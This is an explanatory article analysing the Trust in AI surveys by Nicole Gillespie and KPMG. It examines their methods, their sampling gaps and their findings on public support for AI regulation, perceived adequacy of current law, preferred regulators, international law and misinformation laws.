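# Public demand for AI regulation and trust in regulators: findings of the Trust in AI surveys by Nicole Gillespie and KPMG

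## The four surveys and how they asked about regulation

The Trust in AI surveys are four studies of public opinion about artificial intelligence (AI), published between 2020 and 2025. Nicole Gillespie, a professor of management who specialises in trust, led the first three from the University of Queensland and the fourth from the University of Melbourne, all in partnership with the accounting and consulting firm KPMG. Most of the questions cover how people use AI, how far they trust it, and what good or harm they expect from it. A smaller set covers whether AI needs regulation, whether existing law is enough, who should regulate, and which institutions people trust.

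*Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lockey, Gillespie and Curtis, 2020) reported the first round, or wave, of the survey, which covered only Australia and took place during the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reported on 47 countries.

| Wave (year of report) | Fieldwork | Countries | Respondents |
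|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 24 June to 21 July 2020 | Australia | 2,575 |
| 2021 | June to December 2020 | Australia, Canada, Germany, United Kingdom, United States | 6,054 |
| 2023 | Late 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT | 17 | Over 17,000 |
| 2025 | November 2024 to mid-January 2025 | 47 | 48,340 |

The Australian answers in the 2021 report probably come from the first survey. Fieldwork for the five countries began in the same month as the Australian survey, and the researchers later used 2020 as the baseline for all five. If the answers do come from the first survey, the first two surveys are not independent evidence about Australia.

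Gillespie and colleagues posted the 2025 report in the University of Melbourne's repository on 29 April 2025. It appears to cover the latest wave, because they were still presenting it on their project page in June 2026. As of December 2026, even these answers are almost two years old.

The surveys are useful in policy debates partly because few studies ask people in so many countries the same questions about AI law. The researchers also write for policymakers, and in 2025 they described a "strong public mandate" for regulation. In an interview for iTnews' *Better regulation needed to drive trust in AI*, James Mabbott, the partner in charge of KPMG Futures, also cited the 2023 wave as evidence that Australians expect an independent AI regulator.

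Gillespie and colleagues argue that regulation helps adoption. They fitted a statistical model to the 2025 answers to see which beliefs go together with trust in AI. The strongest predictor was an "institutional" factor, which combines the belief that current safeguards are sufficient with confidence in organisations to use AI in the public interest. When this factor is one standard deviation higher, trust is 0.62 standard deviations higher, other factors being equal. The figure is 0.23 for expected benefits and −0.08 for perceived risks. The researchers call these factors "drivers" of trust, but caution that the data cannot establish causes, because each person answered only once and reported only on themselves. For example, people who already trust AI may assume that the law regulates it adequately.

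### Funding and independence

KPMG sells advice on AI and outside checks that AI systems and companies meet standards, so it has a commercial interest in how firms and governments respond to public worry about AI. KPMG International, KPMG Australia and the University of Melbourne funded the 2025 wave, which also drew on a research partnership between the university and KPMG Australia that supports a chair in trust. The University of Queensland's summary of the 2023 wave, *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, lists an Australian Government research grant and a grant for the KPMG Chair in Organisational Trust. Gillespie already held that chair in 2020.

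The Queensland team says it led the design, conduct, analysis and reporting of the 2023 survey, and the Melbourne team says much the same about the 2025 survey. KPMG's role was advisory, with five of its staff credited as advisers in the 2020 report and several on the advisory group for 2025.

It is hard to say which answers on regulation would suit KPMG best, because stricter rules create work for compliance advisers but also burden the companies that hire them. The item closest to KPMG's own business was assurance by an independent third party. In 2025, 74% of respondents agreed that it would make them more willing to trust an AI system, the lowest figure for any of the eight measures listed. The researchers publish the wording of their main questions and the distribution of many of the answers, so readers can check the headline findings against the underlying numbers. If KPMG's sponsorship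 influenced the surveys, it more likely affected the choice of topics and the framing of trust as a route to adoption.

### Who answered

Respondents were members of online research panels, who sign up to take surveys. For the 2025 wave, the panel company Dynata supplied 1,001 to 1,098 people in each country. The researchers matched the samples to official statistics on age, gender and region, to within five percentage points in most countries. Professional translators translated the questionnaire into the main local languages, and other translators translated it back into English to check for changes in meaning.

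To screen out careless respondents, the team also dropped people who finished implausibly fast or failed the attention checks placed at two points in the survey. It dropped those who failed only one check if they had also given nonsensical or implausible answers, or had chosen the same response all the way down a list.

The samples still have gaps. In eight countries the panels had too few people over 65. In Slovenia, for example, they made up 11% of the sample instead of 27%. Respondents in China, Egypt and Nigeria were more urban than the general population. In emerging economies (the International Monetary Fund's label, which covers 17 of the 47 countries), the samples leaned towards graduates, and 87% of the Indian respondents had a university degree. Gillespie and colleagues repeated their comparisons between countries while controlling for age and education, and the pattern held. This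 suggests that respondents' education doesn't explain the pattern, but it cannot show how people without internet access would have answered.

Every country contributed about a thousand people, so Estonia counts for as much as India in the overall percentages. The 2025 headline figure for the need for regulation, 70%, is the plain average of the 47 national figures. Thirty of those countries are advanced economies, so the "global" result gives richer countries most of the weight and does not estimate the opinion of the world's adults.

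A random sample of 1,000 people in one country has a margin of error of about three percentage points at the 95% confidence level (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) ≈ 0.031). Online panels are not random samples, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

### Which AI they had in mind

"AI" can mean many different things, so the researchers randomly assigned each respondent to one version of the questionnaire to make the subject more concrete. The 2025 survey had four versions, covering AI in general, generative AI (which produces text, images and other content on request), AI that helps doctors with diagnosis and treatment, and AI that helps managers decide whom to hire or promote. Respondents read a short description of their application and then answered the questions on trust and regulation with that application in mind. The 2020 versions covered AI in general and its use in healthcare, human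 resources, predictive policing and personal investment.

Respondents get a version at random, so a clear difference between the groups should come from the application, not from who is in each group. In 2020, Lockey and colleagues merged the groups where they found no meaningful difference, including on whether current law is adequate.

Random assignment meant that only about 250 people per country answered about each application in 2025, which doubles the margin of error to roughly six points. The headline figure of 70% who want regulation also combines answers from people who were thinking about different uses of AI, such as hiring software and medical diagnosis. No group received a version about military AI or future systems more capable than people, though respondents who answered about AI in general may have had these in mind.

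### Four separate questions

The regulation questions measure four different opinions, and their wording changed between waves.

| Opinion | How the 2020 wave asked | How the 2025 wave asked |
|---|---|---|
| Need for regulation | "Regulation is not needed" as one option in a tick-all-that-apply list | Agreement that regulation of AI "is needed" |
| Perceived adequacy of current law | Agreement with five statements, most of them about how the respondent feels | Agreement with four statements about regulation, law, governance processes and safeguards |
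| Preferred regulator | The same tick-all-that-apply list, with government, existing regulators, industry and co-regulation | Agreement with each of five options, now including international law and a dedicated, independent regulator |
| Confidence in institutions | Confidence in eight kinds of body to develop and use AI, and in twelve to regulate and govern it | Confidence in five kinds of body to develop and use AI |

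Need is whether people think AI should be regulated at all, and adequacy is whether they think the current rules are enough. The preferred regulator is the body they think should regulate AI, and confidence is whether they expect an institution to act in the public's best interests. Someone can want AI regulated, think current law is too weak and think the government should regulate it, yet doubt that the government would do it well. Lockey and colleagues noticed this combination in 2020, when most Australians chose government regulation but only about a third had high confidence in the federal government to do it.

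Confidence in an organization to develop and use AI is different from confidence in it to regulate AI. A hospital, for example, might use AI well but be unsuited to regulating it. The 2020 survey asked about both kinds of confidence, but the 2025 report gives results only for developing and using AI.

### From answers to percentages

Most of the agreement questions use a seven-point scale: strongly disagree (1), disagree, somewhat disagree, neutral (4), somewhat agree, agree and strongly agree (7). The published "% agree" adds together the top three answers. This makes the results easy to read but hides how strongly people agree. A country would score 100% whether everyone "somewhat agrees" or everyone "strongly agrees". For perceived adequacy, the researchers also combine the answers to all four statements into one figure, which was 43% in 2025.

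The 2025 report includes "don't know" answers in its percentages if at least 5% of respondents choose that option. If fewer do, the researchers remove those answers and recalculate. For example, if 50% of a sample agree and 4% don't know, the published figure becomes 52% (50 ÷ 96). The effect is small, but it can move a result from just under half to just over.

The reports sometimes also give means, not always on the scale a reader would expect. For the need for regulation, Gillespie and colleagues report 71% agreement in both 2022 and 2024, with means of 2.5 and 2.6. These means can't be on a seven-point scale, because if 71% of people choose 5 or higher, the mean must be at least 3.84. They fit a three-point coding, with 1 for disagree, 2 for unsure and 3 for agree. With this coding, the 2025 split across all countries (17% disagree, 13% unsure, 70% agree) would give a mean of 2.53.

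Confidence questions use a five-point scale, and the reported share depends heavily on the cut-off. In 2020 the researchers mostly quoted the share with "high or complete" confidence, but in 2025 they mostly quoted "moderate to high". In the advanced economies in 2025, 26% had high confidence in their government to develop and use AI, and another 32% had moderate confidence. The report's text therefore gives 58%, while the 2020 cut-off would have given 26%.

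A further problem is acquiescence, the tendency of some respondents to agree with a statement regardless of its content. The 2025 questions on need, adequacy and preferred regulator all use agree-or-disagree statements, and for nearly all of them "agree" is the favourable answer. Acquiescence would therefore inflate support for regulation, satisfaction with current law and approval of every proposed regulator. The screening for careless answers catches some of the worst cases, but not people who read each item and lean mildly towards "yes". One 2025 statement, that there is too much regulation of AI, is worded in the opposite direction and offers a partial check. The 2020 tick-box list and the confidence scales are less exposed because neither presents a claim to agree with.

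### Comparing one wave with another

Changes in countries, applications and wording limit comparisons over time. The University of Queensland team could measure change since 2020 only in the five countries covered by the 2021 report. To measure change between 2022 and 2024, Gillespie and colleagues used only the 17 countries and three applications (AI in general, healthcare and human resources) included in both surveys. They left out generative AI, which was new in 2024, and recalculated combined scores from items that were the same or nearly the same in both years.

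Different people answered each survey, so comparing the results can show how a population's answers changed, but not whether individuals changed their minds. The researchers reported a difference between countries or groups only if it was statistically significant at p < .001 and explained at least about 3% of the variation in answers. For a change over time, they required only the significance test, reasoning that small shifts across a whole population can still be informative. With samples this large, a statistically significant change may be slight.

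In the countries and applications covered by both the 2023 and 2025 waves, the mean rating of whether current safeguards were sufficient was 4.0 each time, the neutral point of the scale. The headline share of people who thought safeguards sufficient rose from 39% to 43%, but these percentages are not directly comparable because the 2025 figure includes thirty more countries and a fourth application.

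## How many people want AI regulated, and whether they think current laws are enough

Most people in every wave said that AI needs regulation: 96% in Australia in the 2020 wave, 81% across five countries in 2021, 71% across 17 countries in 2023 and 70% across 47 countries in 2025. The decline is not evidence that public support for regulation fell, because the question and the countries both changed. When Gillespie and colleagues compared the last two waves using the same 17 countries and the same applications of AI, they found 71% both times.

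### Why the figure fell from 96%

The 96% figure comes from a question in which Lockey and colleagues asked Australians to complete the sentence "AI should be regulated by" by ticking every answer that applied. Only 4% ticked "Regulation is not needed". The 96% is everyone else, including people who were unsure and people who skimmed the list and ticked too few boxes. In the University of Queensland's *Australians have low trust in artificial intelligence*, an article for general readers, the researchers wrote that 96% of Australians "expect AI to be regulated" and did not mention the list.

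In 2025, 17% of respondents said that regulation was not needed, so counting everyone else as wanting regulation would have given 83% instead of 70%. The counting method therefore explains about half of the 26-point gap between 2020 and 2025. The change of countries explains little of the rest, because Australia's own figure had already fallen to 70% in the 2023 survey. The opening words of the 2020 list probably also made some difference, because they were written as if AI should be regulated and the only question was who should do it.

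The addition of new countries does not explain most of the drop from 81% in the 2021 report to 71% in the 2023 report. Four of the five countries in the 2021 report averaged about 72% in the 2023 wave. Gillespie and colleagues reported 70% for Australia, 73% for Canada, 65% for Germany and 78% for the United Kingdom. The percentages alone cannot show whether the drop came from the wording of the question or from a change in people's opinions.

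The two latest waves may also both have used a negatively worded statement. The 2023 figure is the share of people who disagreed that AI regulation is not needed. The 2025 report labels its figure as agreement that regulation "is needed", but the published means of 2.5 and 2.6 suggest that respondents saw the negative statement again. On a seven-point scale, where 2 stands for "disagree" and 3 for "somewhat disagree", these means would fit most people disagreeing that regulation is not needed. A three-point coding would also explain the means, and the report does not confirm that the negative statement was used.

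If the inference is right, acquiescence would make the 70% understate support for regulation. People who agree with whatever they read would agree that regulation is not needed, and the researchers would count them as opponents.

In 2025, most people in every country surveyed except India (48%) supported AI regulation, from 57% in the United Arab Emirates to 86% in Finland. The range was similar in 2023, from 47% in India and 56% in China to 82% in South Korea and 83% in Israel.

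### Whether current laws are enough

To measure perceived adequacy, the 2025 questionnaire asked people how far they agreed with four statements:

- there is adequate regulation of AI
- the current law helps to make the use of AI safe
- governance processes are good enough to protect against problems
- there are enough safeguards for the respondent to feel comfortable with the use of AI.

On average across the four statements, more people agreed (43%) than disagreed (38%), and 19% were neutral. But Gillespie and colleagues combine those who disagreed with those who were neutral, report that 57% "disagree or are unsure", and conclude in their heading that regulation is not meeting public expectations.

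Only 37% of people in advanced economies thought current laws were adequate, compared with 55% in emerging economies. In eleven advanced economies, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Japan, the share was a third or less. Six emerging economies account for much of the difference between the two groups. In India, Nigeria, China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Egypt, between 67% and 73% thought current laws were adequate. The average for the other eleven emerging economies was about 47%.

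Australia has the longest survey record on whether current laws are enough. In 2020, between 25% and 32% of Australians agreed with each of five statements about current safeguards, and between 43% and 47% disagreed. Combined agreement was 35% in 2023 and 30% in 2025, when 56% disagreed. In each survey, only a minority of Australians were satisfied with the law on AI, but changes in the wording make the small differences between surveys hard to interpret.

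The headline share rose from 39% in the 2023 wave to 43% in 2025, mostly because new countries joined the survey. The 17 countries from the earlier wave average 40.3% in the 2025 results, an increase of only about one percentage point, while the 30 new countries average 44.6%.

The stable average hides changes in both directions. The table gives the like-for-like mean ratings, where 4 is neutral.

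| Country | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 3.4 | 4.0 |
| Japan | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| Estonia | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| India | 5.5 | 5.3 |
| Australia | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| Canada | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Germany | 4.1 | 3.7 |
| All 17 countries | 4.0 | 4.0 |

South Korea had the largest rise in the share of people who thought the law was adequate, from 17% in the 2023 wave to 37% in 2025. Germany had the largest drop, from 41% to 31%. The average hardly changed, but Gillespie and colleagues found a trend towards less satisfaction in nine of the 17 countries.

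Gillespie and her colleagues also asked people whether there is too much regulation of AI. In advanced economies, 20% agreed, 45% disagreed, and 35% were neutral or didn't know. Opinion in emerging economies was more divided, with 38% agreeing and 32% disagreeing. Someone who calls current laws inadequate could mean that they are too weak, too strict or badly designed. Judging by these answers, few people in advanced economies seem to mean that they are too strict.

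### What people know about the law

In 2025, 83% of respondents said they were not aware of any law, regulation or government policy that applied to AI in their country, so most were judging laws they did not know about. Awareness ranged from 5% in the Czech Republic to 49% in China. Among advanced economies, it was highest in Norway, at 32%.

If 43% of people think current laws are adequate and only 17% know of any, then at least about 26% of all respondents think the laws are adequate without knowing of any. That is about three in five of those who consider the laws adequate. The true share is probably higher, because some of the people who know of a law will think it inadequate.

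People who say current laws are enough may be right. Privacy and consumer law covers many uses of AI in many countries, and someone may reasonably assume that a hospital cannot use a diagnostic tool without some check. But their answers probably reflect a general impression of how well their country is run, or how safe AI seems, more than an assessment of any particular law. The same is probably true of many people who call the law inadequate.

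If few people think current laws are adequate, governments might need new laws, or only better publicity for existing ones. Gillespie and colleagues recommend both. They suggest AI literacy programmes to raise awareness, because people with more AI training or knowledge were more likely to know of a law (r = .34 to .42). The survey cannot show which remedy would change more minds, but researchers could test this by describing the relevant law to a random half of respondents before asking whether it was adequate.

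### The case of India

India is the only country where fewer than half of respondents said that AI needs regulation, and this is hard to reconcile with their other answers. In the 2023 wave, 47% of Indian respondents said regulation was necessary, yet between 81% and 85% supported each type of regulator the survey asked about. Since 81% wanted a dedicated AI regulator, at least 34% must have supported one without saying that regulation was necessary.

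In the 2023 country results, Gillespie and colleagues suggest that most Indians think suitable safeguards already exist, and 80% called current law sufficient. On this reading, people who said regulation is not needed meant that no *more* is needed. They could consistently also want existing bodies to enforce existing rules. The reading fits less well with wide support for a dedicated regulator, or with the 2025 finding that most Indians think there is already too much regulation of AI.

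Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content, could explain all of these answers. Suppose 20% of a sample agree with every statement, and 60% of the rest want AI regulated. Then 68% of the sample will agree with "regulation is needed" (20% plus 60% of the remaining 80%), but only 48% will disagree with "regulation is not needed". The change in wording turns a clear majority for regulation into a minority, although opinions are the same. The 20% is invented, but the example shows that a moderate amount of acquiescence could produce a figure like India's.

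Across the 2023 wave's 16 countries other than the United States, demand for regulation tended to be lower where people were more satisfied with the law. The correlation was about −0.84, or about −0.57 without India and China. People who think the law is adequate may see less need for regulation, but people who agree with every statement would also produce this pattern if the question about need was worded negatively.

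Acquiescence is unlikely to fully explain India's result. In 2025, Nigerians and Chinese were almost as satisfied with the law as Indians, at 70% and 69%, but most of them did not agree that there was too much regulation, so they evidently distinguished between the two statements. Still, India's 48% is weak evidence that Indians oppose regulation. A question that didn't ask people whether they agreed with a statement would be a better test.

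### Income, age and who joins online panels

Richer respondents were less likely to want regulation. The 2025 survey asked people to place their household on a ten-point income scale, and the researchers counted the top three points as high income. In that group, 54% said AI needs regulation, compared with 72% to 75% of people on middle and low incomes. The gap was even wider on current laws, which 69% of high earners but only 28% of low earners called sufficient.

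Support for regulation also rose with age, from 61% of the youngest group to about 70% of the middle group and 79% of people aged 55 and over. People with AI training were less likely to see a need for regulation. There was no meaningful difference between men and women.

One possible reason is that richer and younger people get more out of AI. Over 80% of high earners used AI tools regularly, compared with under half of low earners, and 70% of high earners had had AI training, compared with 18% of low earners. However, the published figures pool all 47 countries. If people in India or Nigeria were more likely to place themselves near the top of the income scale, part of the income gap would reflect differences between countries.

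These differences matter because online panels tend to attract better-off people, particularly in emerging economies. Using the gaps above, if a sample had ten percentage points too many high earners and ten too few low earners, the share saying regulation is needed would be about two points too low (0.10 × 21), and the share saying current laws are adequate would be about four points too high (0.10 × 41). Having too few older people would also lower the share saying regulation is needed, but by at most about three points in Slovenia, where the proportion of people over 65 was 16 points lower in the sample than in the population.

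Correcting errors of this size would strengthen the finding that most people want regulation. The errors matter more for the results on whether people think current laws are enough, especially in emerging economies. Gillespie and colleagues checked for age and education but report no similar check for income. Some of the satisfaction with current laws in countries such as India and Egypt may therefore reflect who joins online panels rather than what the wider population thinks.

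### Whether adequate law builds trust

The researchers' main argument for better regulation is that it would help people trust AI. In 2025, people who thought current laws were adequate did tend to trust AI more (a correlation of .67). They also tended to accept AI more (.64) and use it more (.45).

In the statistical model, the "institutional" factor has a path of .62 to trust, but this factor includes confidence in organisations as well as the law, so the path does not isolate the law. The factor also has a direct path of .17 to acceptance, and trust has a path of .43 to acceptance, so the factor's total association with acceptance is about .44 (.62 × .43 + .17). This would be a large effect if it were causal, but the data cannot establish that.

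The measures of trust and adequacy also overlap. One of the four statements about adequacy is that safeguards make the respondent "feel comfortable" with the use of AI. Someone who trusts AI will probably agree, whatever they think of the law. The correlation may also be higher because people who choose high ratings on one scale tend to do so on others. The model explains 79% of the variation in trust, which is unusually high for a survey of attitudes and may partly reflect this overlap.

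If beliefs about the law were the main influence on trust, the two should tend to rise and fall together over time, which gives another, though crude, test. Between 2022 and 2024, ratings of the law's adequacy stayed at 4.0 across the 17 countries, while willingness to rely on AI fell from 4.3 to 4.0. In South Korea, ratings of the law rose by 0.6 but willingness to rely on AI did not change. In Japan, ratings of the law rose slightly and willingness to rely on AI fell from 4.0 to 3.3. In Germany both fell, which fits the theory better. Across all 17 countries, the correlation between the two changes is only about 0.3, which could easily be chance with so few countries.

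This does not rule out an effect of law on trust. Many other things changed in those two years, including the arrival of ChatGPT, and people's experience of its mistakes may have outweighed any effect of regulation. In the survey, 84% of respondents agreed that they would be more willing to trust an AI system if laws, regulations or policies governed its responsible use. But they were predicting their own reactions, and it is easy to agree with a statement like that. The survey gives good evidence that people who are satisfied with the law tend to trust AI more, but much weaker evidence that improving the law would increase trust.

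### Other surveys and changes in EU law

Gillespie and colleagues cite four independent surveys that also found public support for regulation: one in the United Kingdom by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, a Eurobarometer survey in the European Union, a study of Australians by Saeri, Noetel and Graham, and a poll of Americans by Rethink Priorities. This agreement makes it less likely that the result depends on KPMG's sponsorship or one team's methods. But all four surveys come from rich countries or regions, so they offer little help with the answers that are hardest to interpret, those from India and the Gulf states.

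The European Union's AI Act, a general law on AI, entered into force in August 2024, three months before the fieldwork began. Yet people in the countries it covers were no more likely than people in other advanced economies to know of a law on AI or to think it adequate. The researchers attribute this to timing, because the Act's first obligations did not apply until 2 February 2025, a few weeks after the fieldwork ended.

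The Act was due to apply almost in full by August 2026. "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment has since postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. These systems include AI for recruitment, one of the applications in the 2025 questionnaire. Europeans answering the same questions today would do so under different laws from those in 2024, but many of the protections covered by the survey would not yet be in force.

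## Who people think should regulate AI, and what laws they want

In the 2025 wave, a majority of respondents supported each kind of regulation on the questionnaire, from a dedicated, independent AI regulator (64%) to international law (76%). Respondents could support more than one kind, because Gillespie and colleagues asked how far they agreed with each of five endings to the sentence "I think AI systems should be regulated by..."

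| Option | What it means | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International law and regulation | Countries agree on common rules | – | – | 76% |
| Co-regulation | Industry, government and existing regulators share the work | 54–59% | 70% | 71% |
| Government and/or existing regulators | The national government, or agencies that already enforce areas such as privacy law | 61–62% | 67% | 69% |
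| Industry | The companies that develop or use AI regulate it themselves | 54–59% | 64% | 65% |
| Dedicated, independent AI regulator | A separate body deals only with AI | 61–62% | 67% | 64% |

The 2025 percentages add up to 345, so respondents agreed with an average of about 3.5 of the five options. At least 40% must have supported both international law and an independent regulator (76 + 64 − 100).

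People can reasonably support several options at once. A country can sign a treaty on AI, turn it into national law, and leave enforcement to old and new agencies. The options also overlap, since co-regulation includes the government and existing regulators, and a government would normally have to set up an independent regulator. But this format also makes it easy to approve of everything, and a tendency to agree would raise all five figures. The order of the options is therefore more informative than the level of support for each.

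Few people opposed any single option. In 2025, 9% disagreed with international law, 12% with co-regulation, 14% with regulation by government, 15% with an independent regulator and 18% with regulation by industry. The independent regulator came last mainly because 21% of people were neutral about it, the highest share for any option, while opposition was almost the same as for government regulation. People may find it harder to judge a body that doesn't yet exist in their country.

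### From independent oversight to a central role for government

Before 2025, Gillespie and colleagues summarised the public's expectation as "external, independent oversight". In their 2025 report, they instead emphasise that people expect government to take "a central role", and that people in most countries prefer government regulation or co-regulation to an independent regulator or self-regulation by industry. Despite this change in emphasis, there is only weak evidence that the public has lost interest in independent regulators.

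In 2023, support for regulation by government and by an independent regulator was tied at 67%. Two years later, it was 69% for government and 64% for an independent regulator. But the later survey covered 47 countries instead of 17, so these changes may not reflect a shift in opinion. If opinion in the original 17 countries had stayed the same, averages in the 30 new countries of about 62% for an independent regulator ((47 × 64 − 17 × 67) / 30) and 70% for government would produce both changes. Neither figure would be unusual. The later report lists changes since 2022 for several other questions, but not for this one.

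The addition of new countries also explains most of an earlier rise in support for government regulation, from 61–62% in the 2021 report to 67% in the 2023 report. The five countries in the 2021 report averaged between 62% and 64% in 2023, according to country results that Gillespie and colleagues published separately.

The five-point gap within the 2025 results is more reliable because the same 48,000 people rated both options. Sampling error is tiny with so many respondents, but the gap is small in practical terms. The researchers call a difference between two answers from the same people meaningful only if Hedges' g, which expresses the difference in standard deviations, is at least 0.30. If the answers to both questions follow a bell curve with the same spread, 69% and 64% agreement are only about 0.14 standard deviations apart. By the same rough method, international law is 0.35 standard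 deviations ahead of an independent regulator, which would meet that threshold.

The two summaries also differ less than they seem to. In 2025, Gillespie and colleagues described the government option as "independent oversight" by a country's government and existing regulators. Many existing regulators are partly independent of ministers, so people who chose this option did not necessarily want politicians to control AI directly. The answers suggest that most people want public authorities involved but don't have a strong view about which ones.

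### Differences between countries

The averages don't show some large differences between countries. In 2023, for example, South Africans and Singaporeans supported an independent regulator almost equally, but differed greatly in their support for regulation by their governments.

| Country (2023 wave) | Independent regulator | Government and/or existing regulators | Co-regulation | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
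| South Africa | 73% | 54% | 68% | 71% |
| Germany | 64% | 52–55% | 52–55% | 52–55% |
| France | 64% | 61% | 63% | 54% |
| Singapore | 72% | 80% | 81% | 75% |

With about 1,000 respondents per country, a three-point gap between two options, as in France, could easily be due to chance. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the larger gaps in South Africa (19 points) and Germany (at least 9 points), so there is good reason to think the public in those two countries prefers a new, independent body.

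Elsewhere, other options had the most support. The Dutch most often supported regulation by government and existing regulators (74%). Israelis most often supported co-regulation (72%), and only half of them supported an independent regulator, the lowest share of any country surveyed. In Japan, more people supported regulation by industry (61%) than by government (55%). Americans most often supported co-regulation (60%), while 53% supported regulation by the government or existing regulators.

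In the United Kingdom, between 69% and 76% of respondents supported each of the three options involving a public authority, while 57% supported regulation by industry alone. This is one of the clearer signs in the data that people distinguish between public regulation and self-regulation. In Brazil, however, more respondents supported regulation by industry (78%) than by an independent regulator (66%).

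Distrust of government may partly explain the South African result, but it cannot be the whole explanation. In South Africa, 52% of people had little or no confidence in their government to develop and govern AI. In the UK, 45% said the same, yet at least 69% of Britons wanted their government or existing regulators to regulate AI.

### The case for an Australian AI regulator

The 2023 results soon became part of the debate over AI policy. iTnews quoted KPMG's James Mabbott on Australians' wish for an independent AI regulator and presented the need for one as a particular conclusion of the research.

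Mabbott was right that many Australians supported a dedicated AI regulator. In the 2023 wave, 72% agreed that one should regulate AI, but 72% also agreed that the government or existing regulators should do it. A minister could equally have cited the survey to justify leaving AI to the existing privacy and consumer agencies.

Because 72% of Australians agreed with each option, at least 44% agreed with both, and at most 28% wanted a dedicated regulator without also supporting regulation by the government or existing regulators. The survey is therefore not evidence that most Australians would be dissatisfied if existing agencies did the work, or that they would object to a new body.

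The choice between a new regulator and existing agencies matters because each has different drawbacks. A new regulator could build technical expertise and give the public one place to complain. But it would need money and staff, and its powers could overlap with those of agencies that already deal with medical devices, discrimination or consumer protection. Existing agencies know their own fields, but none of them may fully cover AI systems that are used across several fields. None of these considerations appeared in the survey.

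Researchers could find out which approach Australians prefer by describing both, including their main drawbacks, and asking people to choose one or answer "no preference". If most people chose "no preference", the government would be fairly free to choose how to regulate AI, even though the public wants some kind of regulation.

Opponents of an independent regulator could cite the 2025 report, because its global summary ranks that option below government regulation and co-regulation. That argument would also be weak, since the gaps are small and the summary describes 47 countries rather than Australia specifically. Australia, Canada and India were still debating proposed AI laws when the researchers collected the report's data.

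### International law

International law was the most popular option in most countries in 2025, and support for it ranged from 60% to 86% across the countries surveyed. By contrast, the share of people who said that AI needs regulation at all was as low as 48% in India.

Gillespie and colleagues suggest that people may recognise that AI crosses borders. Many AI services operate in dozens of countries, and the companies behind them are often based abroad, where a national regulator has little power over them. The researchers therefore recommend that governments coordinate their rules and support common global standards.

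This explanation is plausible, but the survey didn't ask people for their reasons. It also fits some uses of AI better than others. A chatbot may come from a foreign company, while a hospital's diagnostic tool or an employer's hiring software is already subject to national rules on medicine or employment. The survey randomly assigned people to different applications, so researchers could use its data to test the explanation. If concern about borders explains the result, support for international law should be higher among people asked about generative AI than among those asked about healthcare or hiring.

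Another possibility is that international law is the easiest option to agree with, because the item doesn't name a treaty or an organisation, or mention any concessions. Real agreements usually require some. A country might have to admit foreign inspectors, accept rules that its own parliament would not have chosen, or hold back its companies while rivals outside the agreement carry on. Someone who likes the general idea of international rules could reject all of these.

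Opinion also depends on which countries would regulate AI. Pew Research Center's *More people trust their own country and the EU to regulate AI* reports that people trust the United States and China less than their own countries or the European Union. Yet an effective agreement would probably need both the United States and China. The six big technology companies that the 2025 questionnaire gave as examples (Apple, Meta, Google, Huawei, OpenAI and Tencent) are all American or Chinese.

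Pew Research Center's finding is consistent with the support for international law, because people could want a treaty to bind China precisely because they distrust it as a regulator. But the finding suggests the 76% would split if they had to consider who would write and enforce the rules. A better question would describe a specific agreement and randomly vary its terms, for example by telling only half the sample that it would allow foreign inspections. The difference in responses between the two halves would show how much support depends on keeping national control.

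Shortly after the survey's fieldwork, 58 countries signed the agreement from the Paris AI Action Summit, an international meeting on AI policy, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not. At least 60% of respondents in those two countries had said that international law should regulate AI. This suggests a gap between governments and voters, although the survey had no question about the Paris agreement, and supporters of international law may disagree about whether it was a good one.

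People may also have been thinking of something less binding than law. In the same survey, 83% agreed that they would be more willing to trust an AI system if it adhered to international AI standards. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes such standards, which are generally voluntary. Governments can base regulation on them, and the researchers recommend them partly because they make different countries' rules easier to reconcile. Common standards would be easier to achieve than a treaty, but on their own they would not give anyone the power to punish a company that ignored them.

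### Laws against AI-generated misinformation

Of the specific measures, laws to prevent the spread of AI-generated misinformation had the most support, at 88% in 2025. Stronger fact-checking by news and social media companies had 86% support, as did requiring these companies to make sure that people can detect AI-generated content.

Gillespie and colleagues say that 87% of respondents want laws, fact-checking and methods of detection. This is the average of the three figures, not the share who agreed with all three measures. That share must be between 60% (88 + 86 + 86 − 200) and 86%, and is probably near the top of this range because people who support one measure are likely to support the others.

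The 88% is also above the 70% who said AI regulation is needed, so at least 18% of respondents wanted a law against AI-generated misinformation without agreeing that AI needs regulation. Some of them may see this as a law about the media rather than AI. Others may find it easier to support a law when the question names a harm. The two questions also differ in tone, because few people would say they favour misinformation.

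Many respondents were worried about the problem:

- 70% said they find it hard to trust online information because they don't know whether it is real or AI-generated
- 64% were concerned that AI-generated content or bots are manipulating elections
- 47% were confident that they could identify AI-generated misinformation.

The researchers conclude that AI-generated misinformation is eroding trust in online content. The answers show that distrust is common, but the report gives no earlier figures to show a decline. The first statement also combines two claims, that people find online information hard to trust and that AI is the reason, so someone who distrusts the internet for other reasons might still agree. The statement about elections presents manipulation as already happening, and the fieldwork began in November 2024, the month of a US presidential election. Both may have raised the figure.

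No question covered who should decide what counts as misinformation. That is the main difficulty with misinformation laws, because whoever decides could make mistakes or suppress political opponents. A person might accept a court's decision that a fake video of a candidate is illegal, but not want a government department to rule on disputed claims about immigration or vaccines. The questionnaire also didn't mention satire, penalties or freedom of expression. The 88% is good evidence that people want governments to act, but it doesn't measure how much restriction on speech they would accept.

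This objection applies more to some of the three measures than to others. Fact-checking requires someone to judge whether a claim is true, although a company can add a correction without removing the original post. Labelling requires a judgment only about where the content came from, so a watermark can mark a picture as AI-generated whether or not it is misleading. Labels would miss false content made without AI, and people who want to deceive may remove them or use tools that don't add them. Still, governments could act on the 86% support for detection without deciding what is true.

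The EU's AI Act already follows this approach. Gillespie and colleagues point out that it gives people a right to know when they are dealing with certain AI applications, such as chatbots. But they also note that some social media companies were reducing fact-checking at about the time of the survey. It is unclear whether the public would want governments to force companies to reverse these cuts, because respondents were asked whether companies "should implement" stronger fact-checking. A person could agree with that and still think the decision should be left to the companies.

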